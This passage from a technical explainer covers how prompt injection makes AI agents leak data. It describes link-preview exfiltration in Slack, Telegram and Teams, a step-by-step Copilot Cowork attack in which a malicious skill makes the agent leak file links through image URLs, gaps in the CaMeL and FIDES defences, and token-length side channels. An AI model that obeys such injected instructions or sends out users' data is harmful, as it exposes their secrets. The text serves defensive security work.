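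Lan and colleagues argue that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but Anthropic's figures suggest otherwise for at least one newer model. On a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5–6% of the time with 100 adaptive attempts. Even the lower rate is too high if an agent reads thousands of untrusted pages, so there is a case for a network limit either way.

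### Default settings in coding agents

OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, Anthropic's documentation and Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* describe quite different network defaults for the programs an agent runs. Claude Almanac, an unofficial guide, lists the settings for Claude Code in the cloud, and Vayghan's *Understanding the Terminal Sandbox for AI Agents* explains those for Antigravity.

| Product | Default network access | What users can choose instead |
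|---|---|---|
| Codex on the user's computer | None | Open access, or a proxy with domain rules |
| Codex in the cloud | None | Listed domains, with or without a limit to requests that retrieve data, or open access |
| Claude Code with its sandbox on | None until the user approves a domain | Permanent approval of a domain |
| Claude Code in the cloud | Listed domains, including Anthropic's API and GitHub | No access or open access |
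| Gemini CLI with its macOS sandbox | Open | A profile that sends traffic through a proxy |
| Antigravity with its terminal sandbox on | None | Open access |

Codex has the most restrictive defaults. When it runs on the user's computer, its network access is off until the user changes the configuration. Willison called the same default for the cloud version sensible in 2025. Gemini CLI's default profile limits where programs can write files but lets them send data anywhere, so it helps protect the computer but doesn't stop programs from sending out the user's secrets.

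Several of these limits apply only if the sandbox is running. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, for instance because a Linux computer lacks a required package, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. A company can choose a fail-safe setting that makes Claude Code block them instead. Devin, another coding agent, also leaves its command-line sandbox optional unless an administrator requires it. Cursor lets developers give each project its own list of allowed domains, which can be very short if the project needs only one source of software packages.

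Turning the network off is a problem for most software projects because they download packages written by other people. Codex in the cloud offers a ready-made list of the usual package sources. A good setting for most projects is to allow only the sources on that list and only requests that retrieve data. The agent can still install packages, but it can't upload a file in the ordinary way, and an attacker usually can't read the package sites' logs. A team with especially sensitive code can download the packages first and then run the agent offline.

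Developers can also limit the damage a leak could do. Willison recommends giving coding agents credentials only for test accounts with strict spending limits. Cowork goes further by keeping the user's credentials outside the VM, so a program running inside it can't read them, whatever the network rules allow.

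## Link previews and email: when another program displays the output

An agent with tightly restricted network access still has to deliver its work somewhere. Many people now talk to agents in Slack, Telegram or Microsoft Teams, or have them send reports by email. The agent's developer doesn't control how those programs display a message, and some automatically request web addresses it contains. Only a permitted connection to the messaging service passes through the agent's egress proxy. The service's servers or the recipient's device then sends the request that carries the data out.

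### How a link preview sends data

When someone posts a link in a messaging app, a small box with the page's title and picture often appears below it. To fill this box, a program has to open the page. Suppose the email assistant posts its answers in such an app, and an injected instruction makes it include a link with the claim number in the address:

1. The assistant posts the message, with the address as ordinary text.
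2. The messaging service finds the address and requests the page.
3. The attacker reads the claim number in the server's log.

PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* explains that the user doesn't have to click, because a link preview makes the same type of request as a click. The link's address can hold as much data as an image address. A sanitiser that removes images and formatting doesn't prevent the leak if it leaves the address in the text.

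Link previews worried privacy researchers before agents used messaging apps. Talal Haj Bakry and Tommy Mysk found in 2020 that previews could reveal users' IP addresses and expose links sent in encrypted chats. Mysk's *Link Previews* (2020) recommends showing no preview as the safest approach. At the time, Threema, TikTok and WeChat did this, as did Signal if the user had turned previews off. MacRumors' *Link Previews in Popular Messaging Apps May Lead to Security Vulnerabilities* (2020) reports that in iMessage and WhatsApp, the sender's side generated the preview. If the sender is an agent, whether data leaks may depend on the software it uses to send messages. Slack's own servers fetch the page, so the data leaks even if nobody reads the message.

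### Slack: two settings that the sender has to know about

Slack calls link previews "unfurling". In August 2024, Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* showed how this affects chatbots. Rehberger posted a link through a webhook, an interface for automated messages, without changing any settings. His web server then logged a request from Slack's link-preview program. Willison (2024), in a post of the same title, notes that Discord fetches links too and says he hadn't thought of this route before.

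*Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* (Willison, 2024) describes a different Slack flaw that became public in the same week. Slack's own search assistant could show a link containing private data, which leaked only if the user clicked the link.

A developer can turn previews off for each message by adding two fields:

```
{
  "text": "Your insurer needs the form by Friday.",
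  "unfurl_links": false,
  "unfurl_media": false
}
```

The first field covers web pages that are mainly text, and the second covers images, video and audio.

Slack's documentation is inconsistent about what happens if a developer leaves the fields out. *Unfurling links in messages* states that Slack unfurls all links posted by users and apps by default, but one of its examples is a link to a text page that unfurls only if the developer sets `unfurl_links` to true. Slack's *chat.postMessage method*, the reference entry for its standard posting function, repeats the general rule, but its descriptions of the two fields imply that text previews are off by default and media previews are on.

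The difference matters less for security than it seems, because Slack's servers have to fetch every address to find out whether it leads to text or media. A link can therefore leak data even if no preview appears, and a developer who checks only the chat window, not a server log, will miss the leak. Slack says setting both fields to false stops the fetch. Setting only one probably doesn't, since Slack would still need to know which kind of content the link leads to.

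Slack has other rules that limit previews, but they offer little protection. According to Slack's *Share links and set preview preferences*, links don't expand in a message that contains more than five, but an attacker needs only one link. Users can also hide previews, but this presumably changes only their own view, because other people in the channel may still want to see them.

Slack now advises developers to consider disabling previews for messages from a language model. This leaves the work to each developer, and even an AI company can overlook it. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* reports that Anthropic's connector for Slack, which lets an agent post messages there, didn't disable previews. In Rehberger's demonstration, a programmer asked Claude Code to analyse a source file that contained invisible instructions. Claude read an API key from another file and posted it to Slack inside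 a link.

### OpenClaw on Telegram

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run themselves and control through messaging apps. In February 2026, PromptArmor found that OpenClaw's default Telegram configuration exposed users' data through link previews. Adding `linkPreview: false` to the Telegram settings stopped the data from reaching PromptArmor's test site.

PromptArmor also invited the public to test other combinations of agent and app. Its site logged each preview request and the data that arrived with it. Participants could report which combinations had produced a request and which had not. In *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews*, Apostol lists Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio, and Slack with certain bots, among the exposed combinations.

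A log entry is good evidence that an app fetched an address, but the participant's report is the only evidence of which agent was used. Reports of safe combinations are weaker evidence, because a participant may have changed a setting earlier and forgotten it. The test also measured only whether a preview leaks data once the agent has written the link, not how easily an injected instruction could make each agent write one.

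OpenClaw's documentation page *Telegram* still listed link previews as on by default in late August 2026. Its defaults for incoming messages are more cautious. A stranger who writes to the agent needs the owner's approval first, and the agent ignores group chats until the owner adds them to a list. Those settings keep strangers from giving the agent orders directly, but the agent can still read instructions on a web page and answer its owner with a link.

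OpenClaw can also stream an answer to Telegram by posting a first version and editing it repeatedly. Streaming is optional, but a developer who uses it has to remove unsafe links from every version, for the same reason as in SearchLeak.

### Copilot Cowork: why messages to oneself are not harmless

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, a cloud agent for office work, can read almost anything its user can read in Microsoft 365, and can send email and post in Teams under the user's name. According to Microsoft's documentation, it asks for permission before such actions. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* found in May 2026 that Cowork didn't ask when the recipient was the user, and that users had no setting to change this.

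Approval is there to prevent the agent from showing private information to the wrong person or embarrassing the user in front of colleagues. The exception saves the user from approving every reminder or weekly summary, but it is safe only if the user is the only recipient. A message in Teams or Outlook can contain images from outside servers, and the program requests them when the user opens the message. The owners of those servers receive whatever is in the image addresses, so they are in effect recipients too, but Cowork's approval rule was based only on the person the message was addressed to.

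PromptArmor demonstrated the attack with a Teams message and says that Outlook email carries the same risk:

1. The user adds a skill, a file of instructions for a particular kind of task, that she found online. Five of its 81 lines are malicious.
2. She asks Cowork to review what she worked on that week, and Cowork uses the skill.
3. Cowork obtains download links for her recent files. These links are "pre-authenticated", which means that anyone who has one can download the file without signing in.
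4. Cowork posts a summary to her in Teams, with the download links inside the addresses of outside images.
5. She opens the message, Teams requests the images, and the attacker uses the links to download the files.

Cowork's own window showed that the agent had posted a message but didn't show its malicious part, even when the user clicked on the action for details, so a user checking the agent's work there would have found nothing wrong.

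The attack succeeded in all five trials, but five trials are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. An attack that works about 55% of the time would still succeed five times in a row one time in twenty. PromptArmor first let Cowork choose between two of Anthropic's models, then repeated the attack with the more capable one, Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 searched more thoroughly and leaked more files, including every document from the user's earlier Cowork sessions that week.

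The download links also show a limit of measuring leaks in bits. An image address too short to hold a spreadsheet can easily hold a link to it, which the recipient can use to download the file. A capacity limit doesn't restrict what the recipient does with the leaked data, so an application that relies on one should keep links and passwords that give access to more data out of the model's reach.

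Requiring approval for these messages too would only partly fix the problem. A user who has just requested a summary will probably approve it, and she can notice the problem only if the prompt shows the image addresses. If the prompt displayed the message with its images, loading them would send the data before she decided. Approval is also impractical for scheduled tasks, which Cowork runs repeatedly while the user is away. PromptArmor points out that a weekly review is the sort of task people would schedule.

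Cowork would be safer if any message it sends its user without approval had to be plain text, with no outside images or link previews. The user would still get her summary on time, though without charts or logos from outside servers. A mail program's usual safeguards against unknown senders wouldn't help, because the message comes from the user's own account.

### A format is safe only for a particular program

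In these cases, the leak depended on the program that received the agent's text:

| What the agent writes | Where it appears | When a request goes out |
|---|---|---|
| A web address in plain text | A chat page that inserts answers as text | Only if the user opens the address herself |
| The same text | Slack, with both fields set to false | Only if someone clicks |
| The same text | Slack, with the fields left out | When the agent posts the message |
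| The same text | Telegram, with OpenClaw's defaults | When the agent replies |
| A message with an outside image | Teams or Outlook | When the user opens the message |

A format is safe for a program if that program makes no automatic request for any message the format allows. If the output may appear in several programs, the format has to be safe for each of them. Adding another program can therefore make a safe format unsafe, so a developer who tests answers in the agent's own window and later adds a Slack connector has to test them again in Slack.

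Slack expands an address only if it begins with "http" or "https", so leaving out that prefix prevents a preview there, but another app may still recognise the address and fetch it.

Settings attached to a message also don't carry over when someone copies the text. If a colleague pastes an agent's answer from Slack into another app, that app applies its own preview rules. Removing unapproved addresses before the agent sends the message works in every app, because the app never receives those addresses and so can't request them. The Salesforce web app does this by replacing unapproved addresses with a placeholder.

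An agent that needs to share links could follow the rules that ChatGPT and Claude use for opening pages, and include only addresses it didn't compose. An attacker who supplies the addresses could still have the agent spell out a short secret with them, as in ZombieAgent, so the developer would also have to limit the number of links.

### Who can change the settings

Apostol reports that PromptArmor considers messaging services largely responsible. In its own post, PromptArmor divides the responsibility more evenly, asking the services to offer preview settings and agent developers to use them or pass the choice on to users. It would also like services to allow separate settings for each chat or channel, so that people can set up channels that are safe for language models.

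| Who can act | Measure | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's developer | Turn off previews for the agent's messages | Titles and pictures below its links |
| Agent's developer | Remove outside images and unapproved addresses before sending | Some useful links, and pictures hosted elsewhere |
| Messaging service | Turn off previews for all apps unless a developer asks for them | Previews from existing news and support bots until their developers act |
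| Messaging service | Turn off previews in channels with agents | Previews of links that people post there |
| Administrator | Block file downloads from sensitive SharePoint sites | Downloading, printing and syncing, and opening the files in apps such as Word and Excel |
| Administrator | Limit Copilot Cowork to selected employees | The agent, for everyone else |

The first measure takes almost nothing away from readers, since an agent can describe a page in a sentence and they can still click the link. However, developers have to know about the setting, and Anthropic's Slack connector suggests that many won't. A restrictive default at the messaging service would also protect the users of those developers' apps. Slack can tell which messages come from apps, so it could turn off previews in those messages and keep them in messages from people. This wouldn't work as well for an agent like Copilot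 Cowork, which posts under its user's name, unless the agent marks its messages.

Administrators usually can't change how an agent composes messages, but they can limit what it can access. The download block for SharePoint, where companies keep shared files, prevents Cowork from obtaining the pre-authenticated links. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) notes that Copilot can still use the contents of blocked files in its answers, so an injected instruction could make it put parts of their text into an image address. Since the block also stops employees from opening the files in Word or Excel, it suits an archive of contracts better than documents that people edit every day.

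The same guide recommends that companies forbid the "Don't ask again" option for sending email and posting in Teams, so that Cowork asks each time. This is sensible for messages to other people, but it has no effect on messages to the user, because Cowork never asked before sending those.

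## Typed outputs and tracked data: CaMeL and FIDES

Removing unapproved web addresses from a message protects it in any program that displays it. But the model still chooses the message's recipient and contents after reading strangers' emails, so an injected instruction can influence both. Two research designs from 2025 restrict what such an instruction can change. Both record where each piece of data came from, and ordinary code checks that record before the assistant uses a tool. In Google DeepMind's CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), a model plans the whole task before the assistant reads any untrusted text. Microsoft's FIDES plans one step at a time and hides untrusted text from the planning model.

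### CaMeL: planning before reading

Suppose the user writes, "Send Bob the document he asked for. Its name and his address are in my last email." An ordinary assistant opens the email and may obey a hidden instruction to send the document elsewhere.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes the "Dual LLM pattern" he proposed in 2023, which divides the work between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results only by name, as in "display summary 1", and never receives their text, so the hidden line can't add a step to the plan.

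It can still change a value, however. If the plan is to send the document to whatever address the quarantined model finds, the email only has to persuade that model to return the attacker's address. CaMeL's developers pointed out this flaw, which was new to Willison. Their solution is to have the privileged model write the plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python, roughly like this:

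```
email   = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's address", email, type=EmailAddress)
name    = ask_quarantined("Find the document's name", email, type=Text)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=get_file(name))
```

An interpreter, the program that carries out this code, then tracks the data:

1. It fetches the email and tags the contents with their source.
2. The quarantined model extracts an address and a document name. The interpreter gives both the email's tag, because both are derived from it.
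3. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the policy for `send_email`, which requires a trusted recipient.
4. If the user's policies already list the address as trusted, the document goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user.

The attacker's address fails the check in step 3, however convincing the email was. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a successor design, states that an injection that reaches the quarantined model can only change a variable's value.

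The document's name is as untrustworthy as the address. The email could name a salary file, which the assistant would send to the real Bob. Checking the recipient doesn't prevent this, but CaMeL's tags can also record who may read the data, so a policy can block sending Bob a file he isn't allowed to see.

Willison also sees a privacy benefit. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so a small quarantined model could do it on the user's own computer, and the company running the larger planning model would never receive the emails.

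### FIDES: labels and hidden text

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) attach two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label is either "trusted" or "untrusted". The confidentiality label can be "public", "secret" or a list of the people who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who may read both pieces may read the result. If the user shares the insurer's letter only with the insurer and a calendar entry only with her brother, then only she may read a summary of both.

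FIDES can enforce two rules before a tool call:

- An action with consequences, such as changing a password, requires trusted data. The developer can relax this for part of the call, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing a message based on a web search.
- A tool may send data out only if everyone who will receive it is allowed to read it.

Under the integrity rule, once an ordinary agent's model has read one untrusted email, everything it writes afterwards is untrusted too, and the software has to refuse every consequential action. FIDES avoids this by replacing the email's text with a variable name before it reaches the planning model. The planning model can pass the name to a tool or have an isolated second model summarise the text into another variable. FIDES hides data only if it would make the conversation's label stricter, so the planning model still receives everything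 else.

The confidentiality rule works only if the list of recipients is complete. When Copilot Cowork sent a message to its own user, the operators of the image servers also received data. A developer using FIDES would have to count those operators as readers of the message, or allow only messages that can't trigger requests. In Costa and colleagues' tests, the policy allowed some Slack messages influenced by untrusted text, provided they contained no web addresses.

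The agent's final answer needs the same care. Costa and colleagues normally treat it as harmless and check only tool calls, although their design also allows checking the answer. Without that check, the chat page needs a sanitiser or a strict content security policy to prevent a leak like EchoLeak.

### Narrow answers

Sometimes the planner needs to know something about the hidden text. For example, the user may ask the assistant to create a calendar entry if any recent email requests a meeting. FIDES can have the isolated model report whether one does, answering only "yes" or "no". Constrained decoding enforces this restriction by preventing the model from producing any token that doesn't fit the required format.

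If the answer is yes, the planner has the isolated model extract the date and participants into a variable, then passes that variable to the calendar tool. The planner receives only one bit of information from the emails. FIDES includes an answer's type in its label, so a policy can allow an untrusted yes or no where it would block untrusted text.

By the capacity rule, the limit depends on the number of possible answers:

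| Type of answer | Possible answers | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of eight listed tasks | 8 | 3 bits |
| A day in the coming year | 365 | 8.5 bits |
| A six-digit number | 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits |
| Free text | No fixed number | No useful limit |

A strict format can still allow many possible answers. In the example with Bob, the quarantined model has to return an email address, but the attacker's address fits that format too. Making the model choose from the user's contacts would be safer. With 200 contacts, the answer carries at most 7.6 bits, and an injection could send the document to the wrong contact but not to an address outside the list.

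The label also doesn't show how many answers the planner has received. In FIDES, combining two labels of the same type gives that type again, so twenty yes/no answers still count as "yes or no" although together they carry 20 bits. An attacker can't easily make the planner ask more questions, but a plan that asks one yes/no question about each of 500 emails lets through up to 500 bits. A developer who wants a firm limit has to count the answers.

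In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) object that someone reviewing a particular run cannot tell whether an answer let through in this way was harmless or a leak. A single wrong bit can also do serious damage, for instance if it answers whether an invoice is genuine.

### Leaks through the course of a program

An outsider can learn private information from what a program does, even if every value it sends out is harmless. Suppose a user asks the assistant to check a public page about late payments for each of her unpaid claims. If the program opens the page once per claim, the requests contain nothing private, but anyone who reads the server's log can count her unpaid claims.

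Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe this leak and two related ones. If a program fails only when a private value meets some condition, an outsider may notice that an expected request never arrives and learn one bit. The program's running time can also depend on private data. To reduce the leak through the number of requests, they suggest limiting the number of repetitions or combining the requests into one. A loop that can run at most seven times has eight possible counts, including zero, so its count leaks no more than 3 bits. If the program opens the page once and reuses the text, the number of claims no longer affects the number of requests.

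FIDES doesn't prevent these leaks. Costa and colleagues prove that private values can't flow directly into public outputs, but their proof doesn't cover what an observer can infer from the order of tool calls, their timing or the length of network packets. A stronger guarantee would in effect forbid any publicly visible action after the agent reads private data. The email assistant, for example, couldn't look up a web page after opening the mailbox.

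Under CaMeL's stricter rule, everything inside a branch inherits the restrictions on the branch's condition. In Garby and colleagues' example, a program emails an outsider only if an account balance exceeds a threshold. The text of the email isn't secret, but sending it reveals that the balance exceeds the threshold. CaMeL blocks the email because the condition used private data.

Tallam and Miller propose a strict mode for every loop whose length depends on private data. It would block tool calls that change something, or require the user to confirm them. But their example loop only fetches a page, which may not count as a change, so the rule should cover all outside requests. Either version of the rule also stops harmless plans such as "If the insurer has replied, email Bob", which has the same structure as the leak.

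Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's rule misses leaks through a branch that the program doesn't take. The pattern dates back to early research on tracking data in programs. In this version, the private fact is whether the mailbox contains a letter from a clinic:

1. The program sets two public variables, a and b, to "yes".
2. If there is a letter from the clinic, it sets a to "no".
3. If a is "yes", it sets b to "no".
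4. If b is "yes", it opens an outside page.

| Step | With a letter | Without a letter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | a becomes "no" and private | a stays "yes" and public |
| 3 | Skipped, so b stays "yes" and public | b becomes "no" and stays public |
| 4 | The program opens the page | The program doesn't open the page |

In both cases b counts as public at step 4, so CaMeL allows the request even though whether it happens depends on the letter. CaMeL marks a variable as private only when it runs a line that changes that variable. An interpreter could prevent this leak by also marking every variable that the skipped branch might have changed.

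CaMeL can also leak data through repeated attempts. Its interpreter runs inside an ordinary Python loop that retries after a failure, and CaMeL doesn't track this loop. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a private value, so each attempt may reveal one bit. CaMeL censors its error messages to limit the leak, but offers no formal guarantee.

These gaps probably matter less in everyday use than the loop that counts unpaid claims. CaMeL's planner sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, so an attacker who sends an email has no direct way to make it write the four steps above, but a planner could write the counting loop by accident. Still, the gaps show that tracking rules are easy to get wrong, even for specialists. Garby and colleagues therefore built a small programming language for agents and verified its rules with a proof-checking program. Their agent tests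 its plan on invented data first, so that errors caused by real data can't influence the plan. The proof still allows one kind of leak, in which someone learns information from whether a program finishes.

### Results on AgentDojo

Both designs have results on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and a Slack workspace. It has 97 ordinary tasks and hides malicious instructions in emails, files and other data. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o. In this table, the attack counts exclude cases they judged harmless or wrongly scored, and the averages give the four environments equal weight:

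| Agent | Policy checks | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Off | 152 | 84% |
| FIDES | Off | 21 | 61% |
| Ordinary | On | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES | On | 0 | 50% |

The paper's main claim is that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same policies. Its completion rate was 34 percentage points lower than that of an agent without protection. Part of this gap was due to GPT-4o, which often confused variable names or failed to use the isolated model. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's advantage over the ordinary agent under the same policies doubled to 16%.

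Other failures were intentional, because several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies forbid. About 44% of the banking tasks required the planner to act on what it found in the data, compared with only 5% of the office tasks. An email assistant would therefore lose less functionality than a banking assistant.

Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of this evaluation because most AgentDojo tasks don't need it. The experiment therefore supports using labels and hidden variables, but doesn't show how well constrained decoding works in practice.

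For CaMeL, Tallam and Miller cite a completion rate of 67%. Garby and colleagues reran it on the 16 banking tasks with two newer models, three times each:

| CaMeL in the rerun | Tasks completed, GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies off | 67% | 71% | 5 of 622 |
| Policies on | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0 of 588 |

The attack columns include only completed runs, and with 16 tasks the completion rates are uncertain by about 25 percentage points either way. Still, separating the two models stopped over 99% of the attacks on its own. The policies stopped the rest but also prevented nearly half the tasks from being completed. This benchmark makes the separation look especially effective because in about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack needed a tool or file that the user's task would never involve, so a plan made in advance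 blocked it automatically.

The separation failed in one of the tasks that required following a file's instructions. The planner wrote its program before reading the file, as the rule required, but the program read commands from the file and called the matching tool for each. Only the policies could stop an attack that placed malicious commands in the file.

Garby and colleagues' own agent completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 while its checks were on. It managed this because its planner can approve specific uses of untrusted data in advance, such as paying the amount stated in a file. In 1,296 runs under attack with three models, two attacks succeeded, both by replacing a bill with a fraudulent one. Without these approvals, the agent blocked that attack but completed fewer tasks.

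Both designs also add delay and expense. Tallam and Miller estimate that CaMeL doubles the number of model calls and that checking ten emails can take more than ten seconds. The estimate uses response times for GPT-4, so it is only a rough guide. Costa and colleagues say that queries to the isolated model add tokens and delay, but don't report how much. Combining several questions into one query would reduce the expense and delay, as would using a small model to read the emails.

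### Agents that work together or use a screen

CaMeL protects one agent, but companies increasingly have a coordinating agent delegate work to others. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built such a system from three CaMeL agents and asked it to send a coworker a summary of job applications over Slack. One application record contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent correctly treated the record as untrusted, but then pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as a trusted order from its user and emailed the data.

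The weakness resembles the one in Claude's `web_fetch`, where an application can mix strangers' emails into the user's message. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed it by splitting each request into two parts, one for instructions and one for data that the receiving planner can't read. An interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool results. On a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and zero with the new protocol. They ran CaMeL without policies, so the tests measured only whether an injection can change the plan. An injection could still change a recipient's address within the plan.

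Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because the correct click depends on what is displayed. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner has no access to the screen. It writes a plan in advance with a branch for each situation it expects, and an isolated vision model checks details such as whether a cookie banner is visible. The plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with four for AgentDojo. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks.

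Narrow answers were not enough to keep this agent safe. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. When the vision model reported a banner, the agent followed its plan and clicked on it, which led to the attacker's website. They call this "branch steering" because the attacker chooses among steps that the planner has already written. They tried to detect it by comparing the screenshot with the page's code and by asking a second model, but they also devised attacks against each check. Policies like CaMeL's help little here because a click, unlike a call to an email tool, has no obvious purpose. It can do anything from closing a banner to deleting a file.

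### Blocking by structure or training the model

Developers can instead train models to ignore injected instructions, or add a classifier to detect them. Willison opposes relying on either, because "in application security 99% is a failing grade". Raising a filter's success rate from 95% to 99% only forces the attacker to send about 100 variants instead of 20. He called CaMeL the first credible defence he had seen that didn't just add more AI. Schneier (2025) wrote in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* that CaMeL "seems like an important advance".

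Newer models have strengthened the case for training. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5. None of the 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded. A developer using one of these newer models might see little reason to accept CaMeL's restrictions, which lowered the completion rate on a separate benchmark by an average of 13.4 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5.

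Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the GPT-5.5 result as proof of immunity. The benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the model, and in a large test, attackers who did adapt succeeded against every leading model. The result is also statistically compatible with one success in 250 attempts.

Structural blocking also has gaps, which training might reduce. If the user asks the assistant to pay the bill in a file and an attacker has replaced the bill, the payment still follows the user's plan. Blocking every payment based on a file would prevent the fraud, but the assistant could no longer pay bills. Without that block, a person or model has to notice that the bill looks wrong. A person or model also has to notice when an email makes the isolated model write a misleading summary. These gaps are a reason to combine several imperfect layers, as Microsoft advises developers to do even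 though its own researchers built FIDES.

The policies are another obstacle. In a passage Willison quotes, CaMeL's developers concede that prompt injection is "not fully solved", because users have to write and maintain policies and may tire of approving exceptions. Willison has worked in application security for two decades and still finds such policies hard to reason about. He hopes for well-chosen defaults and notes that CaMeL doesn't currently help end users.

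An email assistant could avoid much of this burden by using the strict design only for requests that need it. If the user asks when her insurer needs the claim form, the assistant can read the mailbox freely, provided it has no tools that send data out and displays its answer as plain text. If she asks it to forward a document, it could start a separate session with a plan, tracked data and one fixed policy that allows only recipients from her contacts.

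## Packet sizes and timing in streamed answers: Cloudflare, OpenAI and Microsoft

An assistant that ignores injected instructions and contacts no third parties still has to send its answer to the user. If the user is on café wifi, the wifi operator can record the size and timing of the encrypted packets. Allowlists and sanitisers don't prevent this.

### Why encryption preserves length

Websites normally encrypt their traffic with Transport Layer Security (TLS). In its modern forms, TLS combines each byte of a message with one byte of a secret, random-looking sequence. *Whisper Leak* sums up the effect on length as follows, where C is a small constant:

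size of the encrypted message = size of the original message + C

Some older methods encrypt text in fixed blocks of, for example, 16 bytes. They round the length up, which hides small differences, but the modern methods don't.

Streaming can show an eavesdropper the length of every token in an answer, because many services send each token in its own message. If a service sent the whole answer as one message, the eavesdropper would learn only its total length. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* gives an example from Workers AI, which runs language models for other companies' applications. Asked about Portugal, a model began its answer with the tokens "Port" and "ug", in packets of 95 and 93 bytes. The tokens have four and two characters, so each packet has a fixed overhead of 91 bytes. Subtracting 91 from the size of each later packet gives the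 length of its token.

An eavesdropper can find the overhead by using the same service and inspecting their own traffic, or by assuming that the smallest packet contains a single character. Some services, including ChatGPT in early 2024, sent the whole answer so far with each new token, so the difference in size between two successive messages gave the new token's length.

### Reconstructing text from token lengths

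A list of lengths fits a huge number of sentences. If a sentence has one gap for a four-letter noun and another for a five-letter noun, English offers nearly 800,000 ways to fill them. But chatbots write in a predictable style, and Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, used this to narrow the choice:

1. They recorded encrypted traffic and calculated the token lengths.
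2. They split the list at tokens of length one, which are almost always punctuation marks. Each piece corresponded roughly to a sentence.
3. A language model trained on ChatGPT's answers translated the first piece into text.
4. Another model translated each later piece, using the sentence reconstructed just before it as context.

They reported accurate reconstructions for 29% of answers and the correct topic for 55%, but their detailed results show that these figures apply only to the first piece of each answer. For whole answers, the attack found the topic in 38% of cases and produced a close match in about 5%. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites 27% and 53% for the attack, rather than 29% and 55%.

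The test for a correct topic was also lenient. For example, a reconstruction about alcohol and sleep counted as a success when the original answer said that alcohol can harm the liver. An eavesdropper would have learned that the user asked about alcohol, but would have been wrong about the health problem.

The attack relied heavily on stock phrases. When Weiss and colleagues trained their model on general web text instead of ChatGPT's answers, its success rate on opening sentences fell to 5%. Grouping tokens also made the attack less successful. OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, sent tokens in pairs, and the attack found the topic of only 18% of opening sentences there.

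Cloudflare reproduced the researchers' examples but found that accuracy varied greatly across other answers and models. It also points out that an attacker can't check a reconstruction against the real answer, so a fluent but wrong sentence may be as convincing as a correct one.

### Cloudflare's padding field

Cloudflare fixed the leak in March 2024 by adding a field called "p", filled with a random number of characters, to every message in the stream. An answer about the insurer's form would look roughly like this before encryption:

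```
{"response":" form","p":"abcdefghijk"}
{"response":" by","p":"ab"}
{"response":" Friday","p":"abcdefghijklmnopqrs"}
```

Applications read the "response" field and ignore the other one, so developers didn't have to change their code. Cloudflare turned on padding for every Workers AI customer. It did the same in AI Gateway, which passes requests to other companies' models, so answers leave the gateway padded even if the provider doesn't pad them. This default also protects developers who don't know about the attack.

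Random padding becomes weaker if an eavesdropper can observe the same text repeatedly. Suppose a service adds between 0 and 48 characters, with every number equally likely. One packet then reveals the token's length only to within 48 characters. But the padding averages 24 characters, so the eavesdropper can estimate the length by averaging the packet sizes from many copies, then subtracting 24 and the fixed overhead. The typical error is 14.1/√n characters after n copies, or 14 characters for one copy and 1.4 for 100. The smallest packet can be even more useful, because after 146 copies there is a 95% chance that at least one had no padding and so reveals the exact length.

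Models rarely write the same long answer twice, but applications often send fixed greetings, standard refusals and stored replies. If an assistant sends the same reminder every morning, an eavesdropper can capture another copy of its traffic each day.

The padding also averages out within a single long answer. For 600 tokens it totals about 14,400 characters, with a typical deviation of 346. An eavesdropper who counts 600 packets can subtract 14,400 from their total size and estimate the length of the text, about 2,700 characters, reasonably well. Padding each packet also doesn't hide the number of packets, which reveals the number of tokens.

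A service can prevent the averaging by padding every token to the same length. If it pads each one to 16 characters, repeated copies look identical and reveal nothing new. A token has about 4.5 characters on average, so this adds roughly 12% to a packet with 91 bytes of overhead, compared with 25% for the random padding in the example. Tokens longer than 16 characters would have to be split, and the method works only if each packet contains one token.

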